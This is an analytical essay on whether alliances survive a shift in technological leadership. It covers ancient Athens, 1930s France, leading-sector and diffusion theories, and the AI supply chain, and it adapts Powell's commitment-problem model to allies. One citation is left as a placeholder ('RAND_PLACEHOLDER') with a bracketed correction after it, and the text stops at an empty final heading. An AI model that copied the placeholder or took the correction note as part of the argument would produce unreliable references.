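# How alliances survive a change in technological leadership, from past power shifts to AI

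## Alliances and changes of leading power: the basic ideas

An alliance is a bargain between states. One member may offer troops or a nuclear guarantee, another may offer bases or support for the first one's foreign policy, and the terms depend on how badly each needed the other when they signed. The balance of power between them can later shift, for instance because a new technology has made one state far stronger. Some alliances have broken under such a shift, while others have outlasted it by decades. How alliances respond to these shifts is a pressing question in 2026 because the US government has shown that it can cut its allies off from leading AI models. In June it blocked foreign access to the newest models from the American company Anthropic (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026), and it turned down a British request for an exemption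 (Stan, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, 2026).

### Alliance, coalition, hegemon, transition

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, define an alliance as a formal agreement among independent states to cooperate militarily. Stephen Walt's influential 1987 book on the origins of alliances also included informal security cooperation, while Glenn Snyder limited the term to formal associations concerned with the use of force against non-member states. Duffield (2012), in *Alliances*, objects to broader definitions because they include collective security arrangements, whose members want protection from one another. Requiring a written text is also practical, because an informal alignment can fade without anyone breaking a promise, whereas a treaty has terms that observers can compare with what members do.

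"Coalition" is a broader term than "alliance". It covers both treaty allies and states that coordinate without a defence treaty, as Saudi Arabia did with the United States and several NATO members in the Gulf War of 1991.

A hegemon is a state so much stronger than the others that it can set most of the rules, whether by consent or by pressure. Scholars disagree about how much consent hegemony implies. *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity* describes it as a single state's leadership in creating and maintaining the basic rules of the international system. *Hegemonic Legitimacy (and its Absence) in Classical Greece* reserves the word for leadership that others follow willingly. The looser sense is more useful for studying shifts in power because it leaves open whether others still follow willingly after the leader has pulled further ahead.

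A hegemonic transition is a change in which state is dominant, or a jump in how dominant the leading state is. *Hegemony studies 3.0* recounts that earlier scholars studied the causes of war during such transitions. Allies can live through a transition in which the leading state greatly extends its lead, although the usual picture is of a challenger overtaking a leader.

### A stronger member or a stronger rival

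The balance of power can shift toward a member of the alliance or toward a state outside it. Athens is the classic example of a member gaining power. In the fifth century BC it led a league of Greek cities against Persia, and over several decades it made most of them its subjects. In the 1930s, as Germany, an outside rival, rearmed, several of France's smaller allies stopped trusting France to protect them.

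According to balance-of-power theory, as Duffield sets it out, weaker states combine against a much stronger one. Allies therefore have a reason to stay together when a rival grows stronger, but when a member does, its partners have a reason to leave and perhaps to combine against it. The theory is crude because governments cannot judge whom to fear by strength alone. Walt argued that states respond to threat, which depends on nearness, offensive forces and apparent intentions as well as strength. He used this to explain why Britain, France, West Germany and Japan spent the Cold War allied with the United States, the stronger but more distant superpower, against the Soviet Union. So a member's growing lead need not drive its partners away, as long as they do not come to see it as a danger to themselves.

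The strongest member may also be the one to lose interest. Leeds and Savun point out that a state that has grown stronger needs its partners' forces less, and may come to prefer freedom of action to the trouble of coordinating. A rival can also grow so strong that it splits an alliance instead of uniting it, because the smaller members conclude that their protector could not save them. Both shifts can happen together, as in the early Cold War, when Western Europe had a dominant ally and a threatening neighbour.

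The oldest detailed complaint from inside an alliance with a rising member is in Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*. In 428 BC the city of Mytilene, on Lesbos, revolted against Athens and sent ambassadors to ask Sparta for help. They said that Mytilene had joined Athens to free the Greeks from Persia, and that its fears began when Athens eased off the Persian war and turned to subduing its own allies. The allies' votes did not protect them, because there were too many voters to organise a common defence, and Athens could cite the independent cities that sailed with it as evidence that its campaigns were just. The ambassadors concluded that "the only sure basis of an alliance" is for each side to fear the other equally, so that neither expects to win by cheating.

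Ambassadors looking for a new protector had good reason to disparage the old one. The Athenian politician Cleon, arguing for harsh punishment after the revolt had failed, said Mytilene had been independent, highly honoured and not oppressed. But he agreed with the rebels about the league as a whole. "Your empire is a despotism," he told the Athenian assembly, and he said it held its subjects by strength, not by their loyalty.

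The ambassadors' general rule is harder to accept. NATO has never had anything close to equal fear or equal strength between the United States and its other members, yet it has outlived the Soviet threat that produced it. Inequality alone does not end an alliance, and something other than equality must explain NATO's survival, for instance strong leaders who discourage defection, which Walt stresses in *Why alliances endure or collapse* (1997).

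### Leadership by consent and leadership by force

An alliance is egalitarian if most members have roughly similar power, and hierarchical if one member far outweighs the rest. Members of an egalitarian alliance have to negotiate everyday business, while in a hierarchical alliance the member that contributes most tends to get its way. The National Interest's *How Do Alliances End?* traces this contrast to the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz.

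The strongest state in a hierarchy may lead because the others accept its lead and expect to do better under it than alone. Or it may lead because they dare not refuse, as the Soviet Union did in the Warsaw Pact, its Cold War alliance with the communist states of eastern Europe. An alliance that rests on force lasts only as long as the leader can and will apply it. The National Interest describes the other members of the pact as desperate to get out when Soviet power failed. An alliance based on consent can survive a period of weakness in its leader, but it is less clear that it can survive the leader becoming so strong that it no longer needs the others' agreement.

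A change of leading power can turn an alliance of equals into a hierarchy, or replace consent with force, without any change to the treaty's text. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Regime change and the breaking of alliances*, former CIA officer David Priess argues that this happened to the Athenian league. The Persian invasions had united its members, but in his account that cohesion faded once Athens began to act as an overlord. He concludes that alliances last when the leader shows restraint and the members share a sense of identity. One ancient case cannot establish that, and a reader of the Mytilenean speech could equally conclude that a leader stops showing restraint when it no longer needs to.

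### Abandonment and entrapment

Every ally fears both abandonment, where a partner stays away when help is needed, and entrapment, where a partner drags it into a quarrel that is not its own. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) set out the standard account of how these fears interact and credited the terms to Michael Mandelbaum.

*High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) gives a hypothetical example based on the 2021 defence pact between France and Greece. An ultranationalist Greek government plans to provoke a Turkish naval attack on a Greek drillship in disputed waters, so that it can fight a war over territory with France on its side. For France, being drawn into that war would be entrapment. If France keeps its distance, Greece has reason to doubt that France would help even if Turkey attacked without provocation, and it may look for another protector. If France promises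 support whatever happens, Greece no longer fears abandonment, but it also loses much of its reason to be cautious.

Whatever a state does to reduce one fear increases the other, which is why Snyder called the problem a dilemma. He also observed that a vague commitment gives a state more leverage over its ally, while a firm and explicit one better deters the adversary. A government that wants both leverage and deterrence has to compromise on one of them.

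Rubin assumes that reducing one risk always raises the other, which is probably too simple. A state can sign a treaty that promises help if its ally is attacked without provocation, but not if the ally starts the fight. This reduces the risk of entrapment without leaving the ally alone in the case it most fears. According to RAND_PLACEHOLDER, the United States has used conditional terms like these with allies it thought risky.

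[Correction: the marker that closes the paragraph above is a drafting slip. The sentence should end "according to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*".]

On how often entrapment happens, RAND reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States fought a war because its commitment had emboldened an ally to take risks. They have found milder effects, in which Washington sometimes acted to protect its reputation for keeping promises or took on an ally's interests as its own. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 is an example. Washington had kept its commitment vague so that Taipei could not start a war that the United States would have to join, but The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* recounts that this vagueness gave less protection than Washington had hoped when China shelled the islands of Quemoy and Matsu.

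Allies rarely share these fears equally. Snyder noted that the stronger ally depends on its partner more indirectly than the weaker one does. NATO's European members needed the United States to defend them, while the United States needed them to help contain Soviet power. In *Allies and Access*, Carson, Metz and Poast (2025) add permission to run military and intelligence operations from an ally's territory, a benefit they think scholars have overlooked. When one member gains a technological lead, the weaker ones usually have more to fear from abandonment because they would lose more if the alliance ended.

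### What a weaker ally can do

A weaker ally that doubts its protector can stay loyal, hedge, build up its own capacity or change sides. Hedging means keeping the treaty while improving relations with the other camp. France's allies in the 1930s faced the same German revival but chose differently. Poland stayed with France in 1939, after Britain and France had pledged to defend it. Romania hedged for years, selling oil to Germany while its French treaty remained in force, and then joined the German side. Belgium chose a fifth option and returned to neutrality.

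An ally can build its own capacity and stay loyal. West Germany explored nuclear weapons in the late 1950s and remained in NATO throughout. An ally can also try to make itself too useful to abandon. The United States Studies Centre's *America's Asian alliances will survive Trump* interprets Japan's closer military integration with the United States in this way.

The same choices look a little different when the dominant state is an ally. Mytilene, an ally of Athens, tried most of them. It courted the Athenian people and their leaders, kept its own navy, began new walls and harbour works, and finally turned to Sparta. The Spartan fleet came too late, and the city surrendered.

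### What counts as survival

Leeds and Savun count an alliance as ending early if a member violates it or if the members agree to replace its main obligations. That suits their purpose, which is to explain active changes of policy. It is the wrong measure of whether a partnership can outlast a shift in power, because allies who write new terms when the old ones no longer fit are continuing their partnership.

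Looking only at the treaty leads to the opposite mistake. Governments may keep an alliance they would no longer sign, Leeds and Savun observe, because ending it is costly. Romania's treaty with France formally lasted until the French defeat of June 1940, long after Romania had begun to move towards Germany. Survival therefore needs three tests:

1. **The treaty stands.** The members have not broken it or let it lapse, though they may have renegotiated it.
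2. **The members still coordinate.** They consult and plan together, including when doing so costs them something.
3. **The weaker members keep a real say.** They can sometimes change or stop a decision that the strongest member wants.

An alliance can pass one test and fail another. The Warsaw Pact had a treaty and considerable military coordination for most of its existence, but its smaller members had little say. Coordination is also a matter of degree. France left NATO's integrated military command in the 1960s but remained a party to the treaty.

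The third test is the hardest to apply. Formal votes are weak evidence, as the Athenian league showed, and a member that never objects may agree with the strongest member or may have given up. The best evidence comes from disputes in which the strongest member gave way to its allies.

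## How a technological lead becomes power over other states

When a country's companies own the best technology, its government gains power over other states only once that lead produces something those states want or fear, such as wealth, better weapons or control over a product they cannot replace. Allies have a large stake in how fast this happens. Over forty years, they can learn the technology themselves or renegotiate while they still have something to offer, but two years is probably too short for either. Scholars of earlier industrial revolutions disagree about both how this happens and how long it takes.

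### Two readings of the Second Industrial Revolution

The older account focuses on leading sectors, a few new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argued that states grow at uneven rates and that one that pulls ahead will eventually try to rewrite international rules in its favour. George Modelski and William Thompson tied this to particular industries in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). A country that dominates the new industries earns near-monopoly profits, which pay for armed forces with global reach, and those forces support its leadership. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the historical route to hegemony as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Most of the advantage comes early, before imitators drive the profits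 down.

Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He starts from general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he explains that a technology has an impact only when it reaches its potential users, who in the case of something like electricity work in nearly every part of the economy. So the country that spreads the technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it. Success takes decades and depends on fairly mundane factors, such as how many ordinary engineers a country trains.

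The two accounts differ on the period from about 1870 to 1914, when Britain lost its industrial lead. In the leading-sector account, Britain had dominated cotton and iron but failed to dominate steel, chemicals and electrical equipment, the industries that came next. Germany and the United States took the lead in those and became the two contenders to succeed Britain. This account fits the broad outline of events, but it explains less well why the United States finished so far ahead of Germany, whose firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes just before the First World War.

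Ding attributes the early American gains to machine tools and interchangeable parts. American manufacturers carried precision machinery from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers who could adapt it. Electricity spread too slowly to explain those gains. Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David estimated that electric motors drove only about 5% of American factory machinery in 1900, and about half by 1920.

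Ding's account explains the comparison with Germany better, but this does not show that diffusion was the main cause. The United States also had a much larger home market, plentiful raw materials and mass immigration, and there have been too few industrial revolutions to separate these influences cleanly. Which account is right matters to a state allied with the technological leader. The ally can keep up by adopting new technology well if Ding is right, but if Modelski and Thompson are right, an ally that misses the early decades has already lost most of its bargaining power.

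### The case for a fast, concentrated shift to the AI leader

The main argument that a lead in AI could quickly become power over other states is that AI may come to do the research that improves AI, which steel and electricity could not do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this view the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI systems to take over most AI research, so that progress no longer depends on the supply of human experts. In their view, whoever reaches this point first, even by a small margin, would then improve faster than its rivals and use the resulting systems to develop weapons and cyber capabilities that could neutralise a rival's defences at little cost. The doctrine assumes that the leader can keep such systems under control, but many people who expect equally fast progress doubt this.

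A simple calculation shows why adherents care about small leads. Suppose AI capability doubles every *D* months and a follower travels the same path *L* months behind. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lag and a doubling time of one year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would make the leader eight times as capable. These figures are only illustrative, because no single number measures capability, but they show how a three-month lead can become far more useful to the leader without getting any longer. Amadori and colleagues quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

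American spending is the other reason to expect concentration. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), citing the Stanford AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States, against a reported $12.4 billion in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on infrastructure for AI.

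The United States leads China by much less in compute and AI models than in private investment. American private investment was about 23 times China's. In compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, the ratio was about 5 to 1. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the United States about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of AI processors in May 2025, and China 15%. In notable new models the ratio was less than 2 to 1, with 59 American and 35 Chinese models in 2025, according to a South Korean science ministry count reported by Brookings. The comparison is rough because the Chinese investment figure leaves out much state-directed funding, a count of models ignores how good each one is, and data centres that companies paid for in 2026 may not yet have produced anything.

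The gap between the United States and its allies is much wider. By the same count, South Korea had eight notable models in 2025. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI computing centres, offering up to €10 billion of public money in the hope of attracting at least €20 billion more from private investors. Even if all of that money arrives, it will total about a twentieth of what the five American companies expected to spend in one year. Describing AI as a two-country race can therefore understate how far the balance has moved within the American alliances.

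### The case for a slower one

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so patients will not benefit until testing also becomes faster. This is close to Ding's view of electricity. Two of the three had already classed AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

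They also take automated AI research seriously, but doubt that the usual tests measure it. Most of these tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on those. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is only limited reassurance, because stronger models have come out since, and a company can speed up its own engineering without producing publishable papers.

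Monopoly profits will not last long if open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download for free and run, soon match the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Kimi cost the same to use at its October launch as the closed model GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, the only model with a higher score on a widely used index.

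Short lags between frontier and open models are not new. SemiAnalysis dates the first open model to approach the frontier to 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. The gap has not closed, but it also has not widened as the dominance doctrine would lead one to expect once automated research takes hold.

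The true lag may be longer. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers can also tune a model, deliberately or not, to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions were private.

The lag also varies by skill, and it is longer in cybersecurity, which governments care about much more than average scores. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the best closed models of six to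 seven months before.

GLM-5.3 also shows how long a company can restrict access to a dangerous capability. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that the Chinese model had similar abilities and that simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry's ranking of the model is consistent with their assessment. Anthropic had real but short-lived power during those five months because it could decide which defenders got a head start.

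These lags do not measure how quickly economies absorb AI. On Ding's account, the most relevant figures would be those on use, and by that measure China looks stronger than its investment suggests. Brookings reports that China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. Most of those robots probably do not run on anything like a frontier model, so they are evidence that Chinese factories automate readily, but not yet that they use AI well.

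### Chokepoints and weaponized interdependence

A state can also gain power over others by controlling something they already depend on, and can do so much sooner than either theory of industrial revolutions would predict. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The idea comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which set out to explain why the United States, after leaving the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, could penalise European companies for trading with Iran, even companies with no presence on American soil.

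Farrell and Newman argue that many global networks grow lopsided, whereas earlier liberal scholars had expected globalisation to spread connections widely and so make states depend on one another. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and a service often becomes more valuable as more people use it. Central firms also learn more from their position, which attracts further partners. The few hubs that result are very hard to replace, because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at the same time. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and governments discover their political uses later.

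A state with authority over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Before the First World War, Britain had both advantages because its position at the centre of trade, finance and insurance let military planners see where strategic goods were going and how Britain might interrupt the flow. Britain had by then lost its lead in the newer industries, so a hub can evidently keep giving a state power after the state has fallen behind in technology.

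To use a hub on its territory against other states, a state needs legal authority over the firms that run the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. Comparing two networks, Farrell and Newman found that the United States could both monitor and block international bank messages, which pass through an organisation called SWIFT, but only as long as its allies agreed. On the internet, it could gather information without their consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut another country off.

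AI models that run on American servers combine the more coercive features of SWIFT and the internet. Washington needs its allies' agreement to use SWIFT coercively, but not to restrict these models, and its export-control law gives it a means of exclusion that it lacked for the internet. It used that law in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models. Monitoring is also possible in principle, because a company that hosts a model has to process every request its users send. Whether the government can obtain those requests depends on the law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 already allows American authorities to demand data that American providers store abroad.

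The companies that built the technology, mostly with private money, also have power of their own. Segal points out that they could cut weaker states off from models or data in a dispute over tax or content rules. They can also resist their own government. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. An ally may therefore need good relations with the companies as well as with the US government.

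### Who controls which part of the AI supply chain

No country makes everything that a leading AI model needs. The table lists the main suppliers at each step and the states that could most easily cut off supply.

| Step | Main suppliers | Who could cut others off |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia above all) | United States |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon | Netherlands (ASML), with German optics; Japan for older types | Netherlands; the United States where machines contain American technology |
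| Chip making | Taiwan (TSMC), then South Korea (Samsung) | Taiwan; the United States for many advanced chips |
| Memory chips | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung), then the United States (Micron) | South Korea |
| Cloud computing | United States (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) | United States |
| Closed models | United States (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) | United States |
| Open-weight models | China, then the United States | Nobody, for weights that users have already downloaded |

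The United States appears in most rows, partly because its export rules apply beyond its borders. According to Brookings, they cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. But American companies depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, which gives several allies leverage.

A middle power, a state with real economic or technical weight that does not lead in AI, can shift its dependence from one step of the AI supply chain to another more easily than it can escape it. Japan's Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing Japanese models for robotics. It plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so Washington could still restrict the hardware. France's Mistral makes its own models but relies on Nvidia chips and on financing and customers from Microsoft. If the United States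 cuts off an ally's access to American models, the ally can use a Chinese open-weight model instead, and nobody can take back the copy it holds. But it still needs chips to run the model, and it may depend on Chinese companies to release the next one.

Models are probably the weakest of the American chokepoints. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network, and a model that anyone can download nearly fits that description. An ally cut off from American models therefore falls a few months behind, or somewhat more in cybersecurity. Advanced chips have no comparable substitute. If AI research accelerates, however, a delay of a few months could matter much more, and models would become a serious chokepoint.

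### How to tell which account fits AI

On the evidence up to December 2026, AI capability has spread between countries too quickly for a lasting monopoly. The case for a sudden concentration of power rests mainly on a forecast about automated research, which could still come true. How many months other countries lag behind the leader would be a poor warning sign, because that number can stay constant while the gap in capability grows. Better signs would be shorter intervals between major advances at the leading companies, and AI agents producing open-ended research that independent experts accept. Outside evaluators would also need to compare the companies' private models with their public ones, because public rankings would not show a widening gap between them.

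Prices and profits are another way to test whether the companies at the frontier have the kind of monopoly that Modelski and Thompson describe. They have one if they can keep charging far more than their open-weight competitors without losing customers, but not if the price of a given level of capability keeps falling towards the cost of running it.

The slowest test is productivity. Ding's theory implies that a country such as South Korea or Germany could gain more from AI than the country that builds the best models, if its factories, hospitals and small firms use AI more widely. If productivity instead rises mainly where the frontier models are built, even after other countries have had years of access to similar models, his theory is wrong about AI. It may take a decade or more to find out, and governments will have to renegotiate their alliances before then.

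## Why promises weaken when one ally pulls ahead

Any new terms that allies negotiate have to hold when the leading state is much stronger than it was at the signing. Suppose it promises its allies ten years of access to its best AI models. The promise may be sincere, but by the fifth year the leading state may need its allies less and have good reason to raise the price or cut them off. The allies can foresee this when they sign. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would like to rely on the promise, but it fails because the side that grows stronger will later have reason to break it.

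### Powell's argument about rivals

Scholars developed the theory of commitment problems to explain war. War is costly, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why two states can fail to reach one even when neither has misjudged the other. In Powell's model, the states divide a benefit of size 1 in every period. Neither can bind itself to a future division, and either can use force to lock in an expected share of all future benefits. Force destroys some of the benefit, and the amount each state could lock in changes over time.

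States also care less about the future than the present. Each state multiplies the next period's benefit by a discount factor *D*, a number below 1, and by *D* again for every further period. The whole stream of benefits is then worth *B* = 1/(1 − *D*), or 10 if *D* is 0.9.

Now let one state rise and the other decline. The declining state can fight today and lock in an amount *F*, so the rising state has to offer it at least that much to keep the peace. The rising state can give up the entire benefit of the current period, which is 1. From the next period on, it could fight and secure an amount *R*₂ for itself, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. The most it can credibly promise from then on is *B* − *R*₂, and the declining state multiplies this by *D* because it lies a period away. The declining state therefore fights if

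*F* > 1 + *D*(*B* − *R*₂).

If *R*₁ is what the rising state could secure by fighting today, the same condition becomes

*D* × *R*₂ − *R*₁ > *B* − (*R*₁ + *F*).

The left side measures how much power shifts in one period, and the right side is the surplus the two states save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the shift is larger than the surplus, even though both states know all the numbers and both lose from the war.

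Because war is so destructive, only a large shift meets this condition. In one of Powell's cases, war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits and both states are very patient. The declining state fights if its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than the destroyed fraction divided by the surviving fraction. If war would destroy 20% of the benefits, the jump has to exceed 25 percentage points. Leaving an alliance is usually much less destructive than fighting a war, so a smaller shift may be enough to break a promise between allies.

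### The same calculation for an ally

This illustration roughly adapts Powell's model to allies by replacing war with a decision to act alone; it is not Powell's own result. Each period, two allies divide a total benefit of 1, made up of security, trade and access to technology. The weaker ally's bargaining power, *p*, is the share it could secure permanently by acting alone today. Next period, its bargaining power falls to *p* − *d* and stays there, because its partner, the leader, has pulled ahead. Acting alone brings a one-off loss of *c*.

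If the ally acts now, it gets

*p*/(1 − *D*) − *c*.

If it stays, the leader can give it at most the whole benefit this period. Assume that the leader will afterwards concede only the minimum, which is whatever the ally could then get by acting alone. Staying is worth at most

1 + *D*[(*p* − *d*)/(1 − *D*) − *c*].

Comparing the two amounts, the ally leaves if

*D* × *d*/(1 − *D*) > (1 − *p*) + (1 − *D*)*c*.

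If *D* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the loss from acting alone equals one period's total benefit, and acting now is worth 4. If the ally's power is about to fall by 0.05, staying is worth up to 4.15, so the ally stays. If the fall is 0.1, staying is worth at most 3.7, so it leaves. The dividing line is a fall of only about 0.067.

This threshold is small partly because the calculation assumes a leader that takes all it can. Powell's limit allows larger promises, since the rising state can promise everything except what it could secure for itself. Under that limit, if the leader would lose nothing from a split, the ally leaves only when *D* × *d*/(1 − *D*) exceeds (1 − *p*) + *c*, which here means a fall of about 0.17. The table shows both thresholds for several values of *p* and *c*, with *D* fixed at 0.9.

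| Ally's power today (*p*) | Cost of acting alone (*c*) | Fall that drives the ally out if the leader will concede the minimum | Fall that drives it out if the leader will concede all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.167 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.089 | 0.189 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.089 | 0.389 |

When *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, whether the ally stays after a fall of between 0.067 and 0.167 depends on how it expects the leader to behave later. A reputation for restraint therefore matters most for medium-sized shifts. After a larger fall, the ally leaves whatever the leader's reputation.

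Stronger allies leave sooner. An ally with *p* at 0.7 leaves after a smaller fall than one with *p* at 0.3, because it has a better position to protect and the leader can add less to it. More patient allies also leave sooner. If the leader will concede only the minimum, lowering *D* from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the threshold in the first row from 0.067 to 0.175. A government that thinks mainly about the next election may therefore stay through a decline that a more far-sighted one would try to escape.

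### Where the comparison with war fails

In Powell's model, force settles the division for good, but leaving an alliance does not by itself settle it. The leader keeps growing, and the former ally still has to deal with it, now without a treaty. Leaving helps only if it preserves some of the ally's present position, for instance because the ally starts its own weapons or AI programme while it still has the engineers, money and suppliers to do so.

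To include this in the illustration, let *s* be the fraction of the coming loss that the ally would avoid by leaving. The left side of its condition for leaving becomes *s* × *D* × *d*/(1 − *D*), so the fall needed to make it leave is 1/*s* times as large. If leaving to run its own programme would avoid half the loss, the threshold rises from 0.067 to about 0.13. If leaving would avoid none of it, the ally stays however badly it expects the leader to treat it. This is probably the position of many middle powers in AI, which could leave an American-led arrangement but could not keep their present standing by doing so. Their staying is therefore poor evidence that they trust American promises.

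The total benefit is also fixed in these calculations, but a new technology may increase it. An ally whose share drops from 0.5 to 0.4 still gains if the total grows from 1 to 1.5, because it now receives 0.6. It may still object to losing influence, since a smaller share can mean less say over its own defence. But growth gives the leader more to offer its allies, and an alliance is more likely to survive if its members expect the technology to make all of them richer.

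Allies also don't know in advance how large the shift in power will be. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, summarises Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's finding that war between rivals requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building. If a state can fully observe its rival's military investments, it can deter the rival from making them, so the dangerous shift never happens. An ally can rarely threaten the leader in this way, but it still has to guess how far ahead the leader will get. If AI companies keep their strongest models private, an ally may overestimate the coming shift and leave the alliance for no good reason, or underestimate it and lose the chance to act.

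The same uncertainty makes the theory hard to test. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that statistical studies would need to measure how leaders expected the balance of power to change, rather than observed power. Historians can sometimes recover those expectations from archives, but a government that broke a promise has good reason to misrepresent its motives.

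### Hold-up: the investment an ally does not make

A commitment problem can damage an alliance even if no ally leaves and the balance of power doesn't change. An ally may refuse to invest in a shared venture because the stronger partner could later take most of the return, a problem economists call hold-up.

Suppose an ally can spend 10 on a data centre that runs the leader's models and yields 16, for a gain of 6. The data centre would be worth little without the leader's permission to use the models, so once the ally has spent its 10, the leader can demand half the yield in return for continued access. The ally would then receive 8 and lose 2, so it does not build, and the leader gets nothing. If the leader could guarantee the ally 70% of the yield, both would be better off, because the ally would build the data centre and receive 11.2, and the leader would collect 4.8.

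Monteiro and Debs (2018) model this mechanism in *An Economic Theory of War*. A weaker state, the challenger, decides how much to invest. A hegemon then bargains with it over the proceeds and can later extract a further transfer. The challenger expects to keep only a share of what it creates, and that share depends on its military power. It therefore stops investing when its share of the extra return just covers the extra cost, even though the two states together would gain from more investment.

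A state that expects to keep only part of the return on its investment can invest far less than the efficient amount. Monteiro and Debs use a standard production function in which output rises with investment, but ever more slowly. If output grows with the square root of investment, a state that expects to keep half of the return invests only a quarter of the efficient amount, and one that expects to keep 70% invests about half. Between allies, the expected share would depend less on military power than on what the weaker ally would get if it left the arrangement (its outside option).

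In Powell's account, a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger, whereas in their theory a weak state may attack even while it is rising, because peace on the hegemon's terms keeps it poor. They apply this to 1941, when Germany and Japan went to war with the United States despite its far larger economy. Japan's economy had grown from 15% of the size of the American economy in 1929 to 23% in 1940, but it depended on the United States for much of its oil. The United States cut off the oil in July 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

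This case is weak evidence about hold-up in general. The United States imposed the embargo in response to Japanese conquests, so this was hardly a hegemon exploiting an ordinary trading partner, and Monteiro and Debs say that economic motives were only one cause among several. Their model is more useful for identifying the conditions that make hold-up worse. It is worse where institutions constrain the hegemon only weakly and where the weaker state has no large economic sphere of its own to fall back on.

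*States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) describes a political form of hold-up that is closer to relations between allies. A state passes up a productive investment because the investment would give another state more power to extract political concessions. The leading ally might thus demand a vote at the United Nations or a change in digital taxes in return for access to an AI model, and an ally that fears such demands will avoid becoming dependent.

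Fear of hold-up can change what an ally invests in as well as how much. The ally may pay for a worse model of its own rather than build its hospitals or armed forces around a better one it cannot control. Whether this is wasteful or sensible depends on whether the leader would have kept its word. Having its own model may also protect the ally only partly, since home-grown models, like those of Japan's Noetra project, may still depend on American chips.

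### Slowing or limiting the shift

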